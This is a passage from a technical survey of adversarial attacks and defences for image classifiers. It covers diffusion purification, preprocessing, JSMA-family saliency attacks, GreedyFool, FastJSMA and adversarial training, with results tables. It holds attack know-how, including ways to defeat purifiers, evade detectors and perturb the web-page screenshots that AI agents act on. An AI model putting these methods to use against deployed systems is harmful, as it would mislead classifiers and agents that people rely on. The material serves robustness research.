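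*ADBM* (2024) retested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 using projected gradient descent with full derivatives and many random draws. To save memory, the attack stored some intermediate results and recomputed the rest. The table gives percent accuracy for two ways of removing the noise: DDPM, which adds a little new noise at each step, and DDIM, which does not.

| Denoising steps | Clean, DDPM | Clean, DDIM | Attacked, DDPM | Attacked, DDIM |
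|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 45.8 | 41.2 |
| 10 | 84.8 | 92.2 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| 5 | 68.8 | 92.4 | 31.3 | 42.2 |
| 1 | 17.6 | 91.8 | – | 41.4 |

With DDIM, a single denoising step was as robust as a hundred. The extra steps make an attack require more computation but seem to add nothing else. The remaining robustness is real progress over the earlier filters, whose robustness mostly fell to zero, but is far below the 75.28% of the best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model.

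The amount of noise matters more than the number of steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that defences that add little noise were easy to attack, while adding a lot reduced accuracy on clean images. A moderate amount worked best. The paper attributes the weakness of low-noise defences to their derivatives being easier to compute, but low noise may also leave more of the perturbation in place.

Researchers disagree about whether these defences remove adversarial perturbations. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the defence's random draws as well as its weights. It concluded that the defences work mainly because the attacker cannot predict the draws, and that they cannot remove the perturbations. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports a milder version of this conclusion, finding that purifiers often weaken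 or redirect a perturbation but rarely restore the original image.

### Purification in 2025 and 2026

The computing time needed for a proper test remains a problem. Räber and colleagues first attacked a diffusion defence by using another network to approximate its derivatives. Accuracy under attack was 69%, higher than without the attack, so the approximated derivatives were useless. They then ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent on a weaker defence with nine diffusion steps, which took two days on two high-end graphics processors. The estimated worst-case accuracy fell to 14.1% on 64 images that the system had initially classified correctly. Some of the errors may have come from the defence's randomness, since its outputs for the same image differed visibly.

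Attackers can also choose perturbations that a denoiser is unlikely to remove. DiffBreak (2025) makes smooth changes over large areas and limits them by how different the image looks, not by the change to each pixel. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced two diffusion defences on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% accuracy. This figure is not comparable with the 41% to 46% for DiffPure, because DiffBreak limits its perturbations differently. TARO's own purifier resisted DiffBreak better in a test run by its designers.

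Newer purifiers have been tested with varying strength. *NADD* (2026) averages derivatives over 20 random draws and, where it cannot compute full derivatives, uses the adjoint method, which it acknowledges is not exact. *PurSAMERE* (2026) avoids randomness by making its purifier deterministic and giving the attacker the random seed. However, its adaptive attack uses BPDA, so the derivatives are approximate. The paper tries up to 200 steps to compensate, but more steps will not help if the approximate derivatives point in the wrong direction.

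In November 2026, *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* tested purifiers on images of web pages, which AI agents use to decide what to click. The attack computed exact derivatives through every denoising step and averaged them over random draws. The researchers also ran the attack for longer on 20 pages, a check that earlier work often lacked. Accuracy fell by another 2.5 percentage points for one purifier and 15 for another, so the original attack on the second purifier had stopped too early.

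They also raised the budget to 128/255 on ten pages, where the two purifiers were still 30% and 35% accurate. At this budget, an attacker can turn every pixel the same mid-grey and remove all the information in the image. Unless an agent could choose correctly about a third of the time by guessing, the attack was missing successful perturbations. That is one of the warning signs from 2018, and it suggests that the purifiers' accuracy at smaller budgets is also overestimated.

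### When the attacker does not know the preprocessing

Preprocessing protects better against attackers who do not know which preprocessing a system uses. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, studied attackers who see only the label that a system returns. Adding one ordinary preprocessing step, such as resizing or compression, made the best of these attacks up to seven times less effective. Operators of such systems usually resize images for practical reasons and may not intend it as a defence.

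The explanation is invariance, which means that many different inputs become the same image after preprocessing, so many of the attacker's attempts have no effect. Suppose a system shrinks a 1,024 × 1,024 photograph to 224 × 224 by keeping 4.8% of the pixels and discarding the rest. A sparse attacker who doesn't know this will waste about 20 of every 21 changes on discarded pixels, while one who knows which pixels are kept can change only those.

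Sitawarin and colleagues built attacks that take known preprocessing into account, and these did better than attacks that ignored it. They also developed an attack that uses queries to work out which preprocessing steps a system applies. Keeping the steps secret therefore makes more work for the attacker, but an attacker who can query the system may soon discover them.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of unknown preprocessing by giving the attacker the exact recognition network but not the steps before it. Those steps find and crop the face, then resize the crop. The researchers tested three attacks designed to prevent the system from matching a photograph with others of the same person. They combined these attacks with seven face detectors and four resizing methods, on 3,000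 photographs of 300 people.

When the attacker and the system used the same face detector, the attacks almost always succeeded. Using different detectors reduced the success rate by up to 78 percentage points. With MediaPipe and OpenCV, one attack succeeded 22% or 95% of the time, depending on which detector's crop the attacker had prepared for. MTCNN and RetinaFace were nearly interchangeable, with 99% success. The resizing method made little difference.

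Croft and colleagues then optimised each attack over nine versions of the preprocessing at once, five with different detectors and four with different resizing methods. This applies EOT to the attacker's uncertainty about the preprocessing instead of to randomness in the defence. It improved success by up to 27%, so an attacker who can guess the likely options can recover part of the success lost to that uncertainty. These attacks changed many pixels slightly. A sparse attack might suffer more from a different crop because it depends on the exact positions of a few pixels.

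These results are the best case for preprocessing as a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also acknowledges that image quilting may be a stronger defence if the attacker doesn't know all the details of the process. The protection then depends on how much the attacker can find out, and the classifier itself is as vulnerable as before.

### GateDrain

*GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares oblivious and adaptive attacks on twelve preprocessing settings. The target system combines a small network on a device with a large one in the cloud. If the small network's leading class is far enough ahead of the second, the device classifies the image itself. Otherwise, it sends the image to the cloud. The attack shrinks this lead to force offloading rather than a wrong label, and the offloaded images can overload the cloud service.

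Without an attack, the device sent 46.3% of 1,000 CIFAR-100 images to the cloud. An L-infinity attack with a budget of 8/255 raised that share to 99.9%. Gu and colleagues then placed different filters in front of the small network and reran the attack, first without knowledge of the filter and then with it.

| Preprocessing | Images sent to the cloud, oblivious attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
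| JPEG, quality 50 | 85.6% | At least 99.8% |
| Feature squeezing, random resizing | 91% to 93% | At least 99.8% |

The other settings included milder JPEG compression, rounding to between five and seven bits, random noise and a median filter. The adaptive attacks used BPDA with the identity function for JPEG, rounding and the median filter, and EOT with eight draws per step for noise and resizing. They brought offloading back to at least 99.8% in all twelve settings.

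Lowering a network's confidence is easier than making it choose a particular wrong class, so the same filters may do better against a targeted attack such as JSMA than these figures suggest. On clean images, the strongest filters reduced the small network's accuracy by up to 6.1 percentage points and increased the share sent to the cloud by up to 7.5 percentage points, adding to the load they were supposed to reduce.

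## Better and cheaper saliency scores, 2018 to 2025

An attacker with usable derivatives, with or without a filter, still needs a rule for using them to rank pixels. JSMA's 2015 rule requires a fixed target class and a fixed direction of change, gives all other classes equal weight, and examines every pair of input values. Later attacks changed these parts but still ranked pixels by their derivatives.

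### Any class, either direction

In 2018 Wiyatno and Xu proposed two variants that need no target class. In non-targeted JSMA, the attacker still decides whether to brighten or darken pixels. The attack then looks for the pair that most lowers the current class's score while raising the other classes' combined score. Maximal JSMA removes the choice of direction too. At each step it scores every pair of pixels for every class c:

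α_c = the pair's combined effect on class c

β_c = the pair's combined effect on all the other classes

A pair of pixels qualifies if α_c and β_c have opposite signs, and its score is |α_c · β_c|. The attack moves the pixels in the direction that raises the output for c if c is a wrong class, or lowers it if c is the current class. At every step, the attack makes the change with the highest score over all pairs, classes and directions, so it can aim for a different class each time.

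In the three-class example from the discussion of distillation, JSMA with target B rejects the second pixel, which changes the label from A to B, because it also raises class C. The table gives the scores of single pixels under the maximal rule.

| Pixel | Effect on A, B, C | Score for leaving A | Score for reaching B | Score for reaching C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2, 2, 5 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
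| 3 | 0, 0.5, −6 | 0 | 3 | 3, by darkening |

The maximal rule picks the second pixel because a rise in C helps move the classification away from A. An attacker who needs one particular label cannot use this rule.

Wiyatno and Xu's Maximal JSMA still has to move both pixels in a pair in the same direction. In the four-pixel toy classifier, brightening the second pixel and darkening the first would raise B and lower A more than any other change to two pixels. Maximal JSMA doesn't test this combination, and brightens the second and third pixels, as the original attack does. Because it can either brighten or darken pixels at each step, a later step can undo an earlier one, so it keeps a history of its changes to stop pixels from oscillating.

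Scoring the extra classes takes more arithmetic but no extra backward passes, because the Jacobian already contains their derivatives. On a 32 × 32 colour image with 43 classes, the attack must score about 200 million combinations of pair and class per step. An attacker without a preferred target could instead run the original attack 84 times, once for each of the 42 wrong classes in each direction.

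### Weighting classes by their probability

*Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, by Combey, Loison and colleagues, fixes a flaw in the targeted attack: the original saliency map gives full weight to classes whose probability is already zero, although lowering them further gains the attacker almost nothing. For example, an image might have probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 for the first three classes and zero for the rest. An attacker targeting the second class needs to lower the first, but the original map gives just as much weight to the classes at zero.

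Weighted JSMA (WJSMA) multiplies each rival's derivative by the rival's probability. For a target class t, let

aᵢ = ∂Z_t/∂xᵢ

bᵢ = Σ_{k≠t} F_k · ∂Z_k/∂xᵢ

The score for brightening pixel i is then

S_W(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| if aᵢ ≥ 0 and bᵢ ≤ 0, and 0 otherwise

In the three-class example, the probabilities are 0.88 for A, 0.12 for B and 0.0003 for C. With B as the target, the scores are as follows:

| Pixel | JSMA score | Weighted score |
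|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0009 |

Class C's rise of 5 now counts for only 0.0015, so it no longer rules out the second pixel. The third pixel, which mainly lowers C, falls from first place to last.

Combey and colleagues justify the weights by differentiating the logarithm of the target's probability:

∂ log F_t/∂xᵢ = (1 − F_t) · aᵢ − bᵢ

A positive a and a negative b guarantee that the target's probability rises, whereas the original sign conditions do not, because they apply to an unweighted sum. The derivation does not explain why the attack multiplies a and b instead of using the derivative itself. Suppose the target's probability is 0.1. A pixel with a = 5 and b = −0.01 has a derivative of 4.51 and a weighted score of 0.05. A pixel with a = 1 and b = −0.5 has a derivative of 1.4 but a score of 0.5, so the attack prefers it. Carlini and Wagner had used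 the derivative of the probability in their repaired JSMA, and at any given image it ranks pixels in the same order as the derivative of the logarithm.

Weighting should also help against distilled networks, whose large logits made the derivatives of the probabilities vanish. If all the logits in the example were 100 times larger, A's weight would rise to almost 1, C's would fall to zero, and the second pixel would still rank first. Combey and colleagues did not test a distilled network.

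### Allowing for the pixel's current value

A large derivative is of little use if the pixel is already almost white. Taylor JSMA (TJSMA) multiplies both parts of the weighted score by the room that the pixel has left:

S_T(i) = (1 − xᵢ)aᵢ · (1 − xᵢ)|bᵢ|, under the same sign conditions

The product (1 − xᵢ)aᵢ is the first-order Taylor estimate of how much the target's logit will rise if the pixel becomes fully white. For example, take these two pixels:

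| Current value | a | b | Weighted score | Estimated rise in the target's logit | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | −3 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 0.2 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1.6 | 1.28 |

WJSMA would choose the first pixel and TJSMA the second, which should raise the target's logit about three times as much. The factor is 1 for every black pixel, so the two attacks differ only where the image has some brightness. Both still score pixels in pairs, adding the two pixels' a values and their b values separately before multiplying.

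### Results against JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack

Combey and colleagues attacked every correctly classified test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10, targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Each attack could change up to 112 input values, counting each colour channel separately.

| Attack | MNIST success | MNIST values changed | CIFAR-10 success | CIFAR-10 values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
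| JSMA | 87.34% | 44.6 | 84.91% | 46.1 |
| WJSMA | 96.98% | 38.1 | 94.99% | 38.8 |
| TJSMA | 98.68% | 35.5 | 96.96% | 37.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the weights, and the Taylor factor adds about two percentage points. The size of the gain depends on the network. JSMA's 87.34% success rate is well below the 97.10% reported in 2015, although both experiments used versions of LeNet. When Combey and colleagues trained a slightly less accurate LeNet, JSMA succeeded on 96.7% of attempts, which left much less room for improvement, and the new attacks succeeded on more than 99.5%.

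The new scores add only a few multiplications to each step and save time by reducing the number of steps. For 1,000 MNIST digits attacked one at a time, JSMA took 3,964 seconds, WJSMA 3,092 and TJSMA 2,797. In batches of 1,000, all three took about 250 seconds, because a batch runs until its slowest image is finished.

The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack remained more effective than the weighted attacks but far slower. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, it succeeded on 99.89% of attempts and changed 25 values on average. It took more than an hour and a half to make nine adversarial examples from one image, while the weighted attacks took 100 seconds.

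The researchers also combined their weights with the untargeted attacks and tried them on 1,000 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

| Untargeted attack | Success | Values changed | Total time, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-targeted JSMA | 91.35% | 20.7 | 3,604 |
| Non-targeted WJSMA | 95.31% | 17.6 | 760 |
| Non-targeted TJSMA | 96.87% | 15.9 | 660 |
| Maximal JSMA | 98.44% | 19.0 | 7,470 |
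| Maximal WJSMA | 99.37% | 15.5 | 6,302 |
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 97.81% | 13.6 | 260,751 |

Considering every class and both directions roughly doubled JSMA's running time and raised its success by seven points. With the weights, the maximal version took eight times as long as the non-targeted one and raised success by four points. The fall in running time from 3,604 seconds to 760 is suspiciously large, since the number of changed values fell by only 15%. Differences between the programs probably explain most of it.

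Maximal JSMA did much worse in a transfer test in which the researchers changed a fixed share of each image's values. With 1% of values changed, the logit version fooled the substitute network on 37% of images and the real network on 31.8%, compared with 65.9% and 43% for non-targeted JSMA. The logit version may do worse because it compares logit scores across classes, so a pair of values that strongly affects an unlikely class can outrank one that would change the label. The version that takes derivatives of the probabilities did not have this weakness and fooled the substitute on 77% of images.

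The choice of score also affects how effective a defence appears. Combey and colleagues added 20,000 WJSMA examples to the MNIST training set and attacked the resulting network. JSMA succeeded on 77.61% of attempts and TJSMA on 92.01%. A defender who tested only with JSMA would therefore have overestimated the benefit of the training.

### Testing the map separately from the attack

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, tested whether an attack needs JSMA's map. They split known attacks into interchangeable components, such as the loss, the saliency map and the optimiser, and recombined them into 576 attacks. Of these, 192 changed one input value at a time and so belonged to the L0 group.

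On MNIST, about a third of the L0 attacks reduced accuracy to below 1%. JSMA ranked about 30th and changed 17% of the values, while the best attack changed 10%. Sheatsley and colleagues concluded that JSMA was "held back by its saliency map". Replacing the map with one derived from DeepFool, or ranking by the plain gradient with no map, was almost always better. Over all datasets and all three norms, using no map was better in 131 of the 187 statistically significant comparisons.

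The paper's version of JSMA had no target class and chose single values instead of pairs. Carlini and Wagner had already found that the original rule works much worse without pairs, so the ranking reflects the scoring formula more than the complete attack. Much of the plain gradient's advantage probably comes from its lack of sign conditions. The paper is not fully consistent on DeepFool's map, since it also describes JSMA's map as probably better for L0 attacks on MNIST.

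Computing the map also requires the full Jacobian, and Sheatsley and colleagues say the amount of computation this takes had been largely overlooked in attack papers. On ImageNet, a step takes about 1,000 backward passes with the full Jacobian, compared with one for the gradient of a loss.

### Trying several step sizes

Combey and colleagues acknowledged that their attacks do not scale to large images. Removing the pair search reduces the computation per step to a practical level, but the attack may then fail. In *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (2020), Césaire, Schott and colleagues ran single-value versions of JSMA, WJSMA and TJSMA on an ImageNet photograph. After more than 3,000 steps, the attacks had not lowered the original class's probability.

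They attributed the failure to the fixed, maximal step, and designed an attack that tries several sizes:

1. Find the value with the largest (1 − xᵢ) · ∂F_t/∂xᵢ, the best candidate for brightening, and the corresponding best candidate for darkening.
2. Draw ten random step sizes for each candidate, typically as large as the room it has left.
3. Run the network on all 20 altered images and keep the one with the highest probability for the target.

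The first step still accounts for the current value, as TJSMA does, but drops the product and the sign conditions. The third step uses the network's actual response instead of the response predicted from the derivative. The attack succeeded on the same photograph in fewer than 400 steps. The untargeted version fooled Inception v3 on all 6,000 ImageNet photographs tested. It changed a median of 64 values and an average of 198, because some images needed far more changes than most.

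### Choosing pixels that people notice less

All these scores ignore how visible a change will be. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2020) added visibility to the ranking in *GreedyFool*. They trained one network to predict where noise would be noticeable in an image, and a second to tell noisy images from clean ones. The first learned to direct noise towards places where the second could not detect it.

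GreedyFool multiplies each pixel's gradient by a weight based on this visibility map. The weight is 1 for the least visible quarter of the pixels and 0 for the most visible 30%, with a gradual transition between. The gradient comes from the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, so unlikely classes have no influence and one backward pass is enough. At each step, the attack adds the top-ranked pixels to its selection and adjusts all the selected pixels. Once the label has changed, it removes unnecessary pixels from the selection, starting with those it changed least.

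On CIFAR-10, with no limit on the change to each pixel, GreedyFool changed a median of 4 pixels and took 0.114 seconds per image, compared with 13 pixels and 1.192 seconds for JSMA. On ImageNet, where JSMA was too slow to test, GreedyFool changed a median of 27 pixels.

Dong and colleagues measured visibility by training another network to distinguish attacked images from clean ones, where 50% accuracy is no better than chance. The table gives results on ImageNet with changes of at most 10/255 per value.

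| Version of the attack | Median pixels changed | Detector accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding pixels only | 188 | 75.65% |
| Adding, then removing | 161 | 75.35% |
| Adding with the visibility map | 243.5 | 68.50% |
| All parts together | 222.5 | 67.90% |

The visibility map makes the attack harder to detect but requires about a third more pixels, because it excludes some of the pixels that affect the label most. When GreedyFool ran without the limit of 10/255, the detector was 94.02% accurate even though the attack changed only 27 pixels. Careful placement therefore does little to hide changes as large as JSMA's from a trained detector. Dong and colleagues did not report a test with human viewers.

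### FastJSMA

Gao, Xu and colleagues, in *FastJSMA*, presented in 2025 at the computer-vision conference ICCV, returned to JSMA itself and tried to make it fast enough for ImageNet. Their attack is untargeted. Instead of the full Jacobian, it uses two gradients, each from a single backward pass:

- The suppression gradient g⁻ shows how to lower the current class t and, optionally, raise one candidate class a.
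- The excitation gradient g⁺ shows how to lower the current class and raise all the others together.

To obtain them, the attack builds two artificial labels from the network's N outputs. The suppression label subtracts 1 from the output for t and adds √N to the output for a. The excitation label subtracts 1 from the output for t and adds 1 to every other output. The attack then differentiates the loss between the network's outputs and each label. With squared error as the loss, for example, this gives

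g⁻ ∝ ∂f_t/∂x − √N · ∂f_a/∂x

g⁺ ∝ ∂f_t/∂x − Σ_{j≠t} ∂f_j/∂x

Both are weighted sums over the classes in the Jacobian, so backpropagation can compute each one without computing every class's derivatives separately. The attack divides each gradient by its average absolute value, multiplies the suppression gradient by N and adds the two to score each pixel. It discards low-scoring pixels and changes one high-scoring pixel per step. The factor N gives suppression ten times the weight of excitation on CIFAR-10 and a thousand times on ImageNet, so excitation can hardly affect the pixel ranking on ImageNet.

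Gao and colleagues describe this as mathematically equivalent to JSMA's computation, but it is an approximation that can rank pixels differently. Suppose brightening one pixel lowers the current class's score by 4 and the other classes' combined score by 0.1, while brightening a second pixel lowers the current class's score by 1 and raises the others' combined score by 1. Non-targeted JSMA scores the second pixel 1 but the first pixel zero, because the other classes' combined score falls slightly. Without a candidate class, both of FastJSMA's gradients rank the first pixel higher, and that pixel does more to narrow the gap between the current class and a typical rival. FastJSMA adds the two effects where JSMA multiplies them, so it has no sign conditions and doesn't need to choose pixels in pairs.

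The attack tries the most probable wrong classes in turn as the candidate class until the label changes. If none works, it runs once more without a candidate. The proposed number of candidates is the square root of the number of classes, or 32 on ImageNet. For CIFAR-10 this would be about three, but the main experiment allowed ten, enough to try every wrong class. Going from one candidate to ten raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 35.2% to 44.7% and increased the running time by a third.

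The main experiment used ResNet-18 networks. Each attack could change 8 pixels on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 196 on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Microseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random pixels | 7.55% | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 | FastJSMA | 43.98% | 339 |
| CIFAR-10 | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.79% | 11,769 |
| CIFAR-10 | WJSMA | 51.56% | 8,641 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random pixels | 15.31% | 3 |
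| CIFAR-100 | FastJSMA | 45.30% | 751 |
| CIFAR-100 | Non-targeted JSMA | 43.87% | 61,166 |
| CIFAR-100 | WJSMA | 49.78% | 51,065 |
| ImageNet | Random pixels | 2.97% | 8 |
| ImageNet | FastJSMA | 54.89% | 7,908 |

JSMA and WJSMA ran out of memory on ImageNet. On the smaller images, FastJSMA matched JSMA's success rate while taking 1% to 3% as long, but WJSMA remained more successful. FastJSMA also drops the pair search and tries several candidate classes, so the comparison does not isolate the time saved by the two gradients. FastJSMA's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 35.75% with only the suppression gradient and to 30.66% with only the excitation gradient. The excitation gradient does not depend on the candidate class, so trying several candidates cannot help when the attack uses it alone.

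FastJSMA makes saliency-map attacks practical on ImageNet, but it is not among the strongest sparse attacks. GreedyFool had fooled Inception v3 on 94.60% of ImageNet photographs by changing at most 200 pixels, although it took about five seconds per image and was tested on a different network from FastJSMA. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) places JSMA and GreedyFool among the early greedy methods and names sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three later attacks, as the current standard. Gao and colleagues tested only standard networks without defences, so their success rates do not show how well the two gradients rank pixels after preprocessing or adversarial training.

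## Training that changes the saliency map itself, from 2017

Defensive distillation used training to change a network's derivatives, but mostly masked them. Later methods penalise large derivatives during training or train the network on attacked images. Networks trained in these ways have cleaner-looking saliency maps than ordinary networks, and the maps often follow the object in the image. A cleaner map may mean that the network responds less to small changes across the whole image, or that it depends more heavily on a few pixels, which would help an attacker who changes only a few pixels.

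### Penalising the input gradient

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, revived a training method from 1992 called double backpropagation. It adds the squared length of the loss gradient to the ordinary loss:

L(x, y) + λ · ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. A small change δ raises the loss by about δ · ∇ₓL, which is at most ‖δ‖ · ‖∇ₓL‖, so a short gradient limits the effect of every small change. In the four-pixel toy classifier, the loss gradient at the image with label A has length 0.88, so a change of L2 size 0.1 can raise the loss by only about 0.09. This first-order estimate may be far off when a pixel goes from black to white.

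Large logits can also shrink the loss gradient, so a network could reduce the penalty by masking its gradients, as distilled networks do. Ross and Doshi-Velez's networks don't seem to have done this, because they gave the wrong classes higher probabilities than ordinary networks did.

Transfer tests support this. On MNIST, photographs of house numbers and a set of letters in different typefaces, the researchers' networks resisted fast-gradient examples built on other networks but were more vulnerable to attacks on their own gradients. Masking tends to produce the reverse, as it did with distillation.

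### JSMA and what people saw

Ross and Doshi-Velez argued that JSMA's success rate can mislead, because the attack keeps changing pixels until the label flips or it reaches its cap. By then a 0 may look like a 6, and an image that people read as the target is not an adversarial example. So they showed 11 people 30 attacked images each and asked for the two most plausible labels. All the images had fooled their networks, and some were MNIST digits attacked with JSMA.

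| Network attacked with JSMA | People chose the target first | People found the target plausible or the image unreadable |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.0% | 26.0% |
| Distilled | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 16.4% | 41.8% |

Successful perturbations became more recognisable. Participants said the ordinary and distilled networks "seem to be most easily fooled by adding spurious noise", and found many of the other images fairly convincing. But the percentages imply only 50 to 55 ratings per network, so 16.4% is about nine images. The difference between 26.0% and 41.8% had a p-value of 0.07. This column also counts images that people could not read as any digit.

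Even with the penalty, for five images in six, the network chose the target but people did not choose it first. The study used a variant of the penalty and a shorter training run than the other experiments. It measured how the images looked, not how many pixels JSMA had to change.

### Penalising the whole Jacobian

Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, penalised the Jacobian of the logits, from which JSMA computes its map, instead of the loss gradient. After ordinary training they trained the network further with a penalty on

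‖J‖ = √( Σₖ Σᵢ (∂Zₖ/∂xᵢ)² )

They derived a first-order lower bound on the L2 distance d to the nearest wrong label:

d ≥ (smallest lead of the correct logit over another) / (√2 · ‖J‖)

In the toy classifier, ‖J‖ is 4.18 and A leads B by 1.55, so the bound is 0.26, while the actual distance is 0.31. Halving every weight would halve both ‖J‖ and the lead, leaving the distance unchanged. The penalty therefore helps only if training keeps the lead large while the derivatives shrink, and the ordinary loss has to ensure this.

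On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average ‖J‖ from 0.14 to 0.03. Jakubovitz and Giryes report that their method beat the alternatives against the fast gradient sign method and DeepFool, but describe it only as competitive against JSMA. This may be because JSMA limits the number of pixels changed rather than the L2 size of the change. Turning 32 black pixels white is a change of L2 size 5.7, while Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack needed only 1.76 on average to reach a random target on an ordinary MNIST network. A defence could therefore double the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example and still leave many that JSMA could find.

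### Penalising only the less important pixels

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Jacobian Norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization*, combined the two penalties but applied the gradient penalty to selected pixels. For each training image, their method adds random noise, computes the derivatives at the noisy image and passes them through a small extra layer. Training teaches this layer to make the derivatives resemble the photograph, and its output M serves as the saliency map. The training objective is

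L + λ₁ · Σ (∂L/∂xᵢ)² over pixels with Mᵢ ≤ β + λ₂ · ‖J‖²

where β is a threshold. The gradient penalty therefore spares the pixels that the map marks as important. In the toy classifier, the loss gradient is about (−0.53, 0.70, 0.09, −0.09). If the map marks the second pixel as important, the gradient penalty falls from 0.78 to 0.29, and this is the pixel that a sparse attacker would change. Only the Jacobian penalty still limits the network's dependence on it.

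Liu and colleagues repeated the human study with JSMA and report that people chose the target first for 20.2% of images. Their figures for distillation and the plain gradient penalty match the 2017 figures to the decimal, so they probably come from the earlier study. If so, the gain over 16.4% comes from comparing two different groups of people. At the earlier sample size, that gain is about two images.

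On CIFAR-10, the paper reports 57.6% accuracy under projected gradient descent, compared with 46.1% for adversarial training. Another table gives 53.7% for what appears to be the same network and lists 57.6% under the weaker fast gradient sign method. To rule out masking, the researchers strengthened the attack and found that accuracy stopped falling at 40 steps or at budgets of 0.5 and above. A budget of 0.5 is enough to erase any image, so the levelling-off is evidence against masking only if accuracy had already fallen to about 10%, the rate for guessing.

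### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the derivatives indirectly, by training the network on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues wrote its objective as

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, E is the average over images, and S is the set of permitted changes, such as those that change no pixel value by more than 8/255. At each training step, projected gradient descent searches S for the change that most increases the loss. The network then learns to give the attacked image its correct label.

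If the largest loss in S is small enough, no change in S can fool the network on that image. The attack only estimates this maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found similar losses every time. They conjectured that a network which resists projected gradient descent also resists other attacks that use only gradients. JSMA uses only gradients, but its changes lie outside S, since turning a black pixel white moves it about 32 times as far as a budget of 8/255 allows.

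For a small L-infinity budget ε, the inner maximum is approximately

L + ε · ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute derivatives. The squared penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez favours spreading sensitivity over many pixels: derivatives of (1, 1) cost 2 and derivatives of (2, 0) cost 4. Under the L1 norm both cost 2. Squaring also makes the penalty on small derivatives negligible, while the L1 norm keeps pushing them towards zero. Adversarial training with L-infinity attacks should therefore produce sparser maps than the squared penalty.

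### Maps that follow the object

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) compared the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible features, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping for display. The researchers judged this by eye and called the experiments exploratory.

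Tsipras and colleagues also attacked ordinary and adversarially trained networks with much larger perturbations than those used in training. The images that fooled ordinary networks still looked like noisy versions of the originals, while those made against adversarially trained networks often looked like another class. They took this as evidence against gradient masking, since following the gradient eventually changed the image in a meaningful way. This is better evidence than a clean-looking saliency map alone, because it tests what happens to an image when an attack follows the gradient.

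Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, put a number on the resemblance between map and image. If Ψ is the class score, the alignment is

α(x) = |x · ∇Ψ(x)| / ‖∇Ψ(x)‖

For a two-class linear classifier without constant terms, alignment equals the L2 distance to the boundary if Ψ is one class's lead over the other. In the toy classifier, A's lead over B has derivatives (3, −4, −0.5, 0.5). Multiplying these by the pixel values (0.8, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4) and adding the products gives 1.55. Dividing that by the gradient's length, 5.05, gives 0.31, the distance found above.

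Deep networks follow the rule only on average. Etmann and colleagues trained 16 MNIST networks and several ImageNet networks with different strengths of the squared gradient penalty. Median alignment rose with median robustness on both datasets, though it levelled off on MNIST. For individual images, alignment and robustness correlated well on MNIST, but they saw no correlation on ImageNet. A saliency map that resembles a photograph is therefore weak evidence that that photograph is hard to attack.

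Black pixels have a value of zero, so their derivatives add nothing to the product x · ∇Ψ and affect the alignment score only through the gradient's length. On MNIST, JSMA works mostly by turning such pixels white.

### Why L-infinity training makes maps sparse

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, turned the first-order argument about the L1 norm into a theorem for two-layer networks that separate two classes. As the training data and the number of neurons grow, and the attack budget and the usual penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates, training approaches a classifier with the best achievable accuracy. If many classifiers share that accuracy, training selects one that minimises the average L1 norm of its gradient plus a measure of its complexity. With L2 attacks, the L2 norm replaces the L1 norm,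 and nothing favours sparse gradients.

The theorem does not cover deep networks, and it uses a variant of adversarial training that matches the original only for certain loss functions. Its proof also requires the perturbation budget to shrink towards zero, whereas defenders use fixed budgets. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the effect occurs in practice.

Lunk and colleagues measured sparsity in two ways. One is the share of derivatives below a threshold. The other is Hoyer sparsity, which for a map g with d entries is

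(√d − ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) / (√d − 1)

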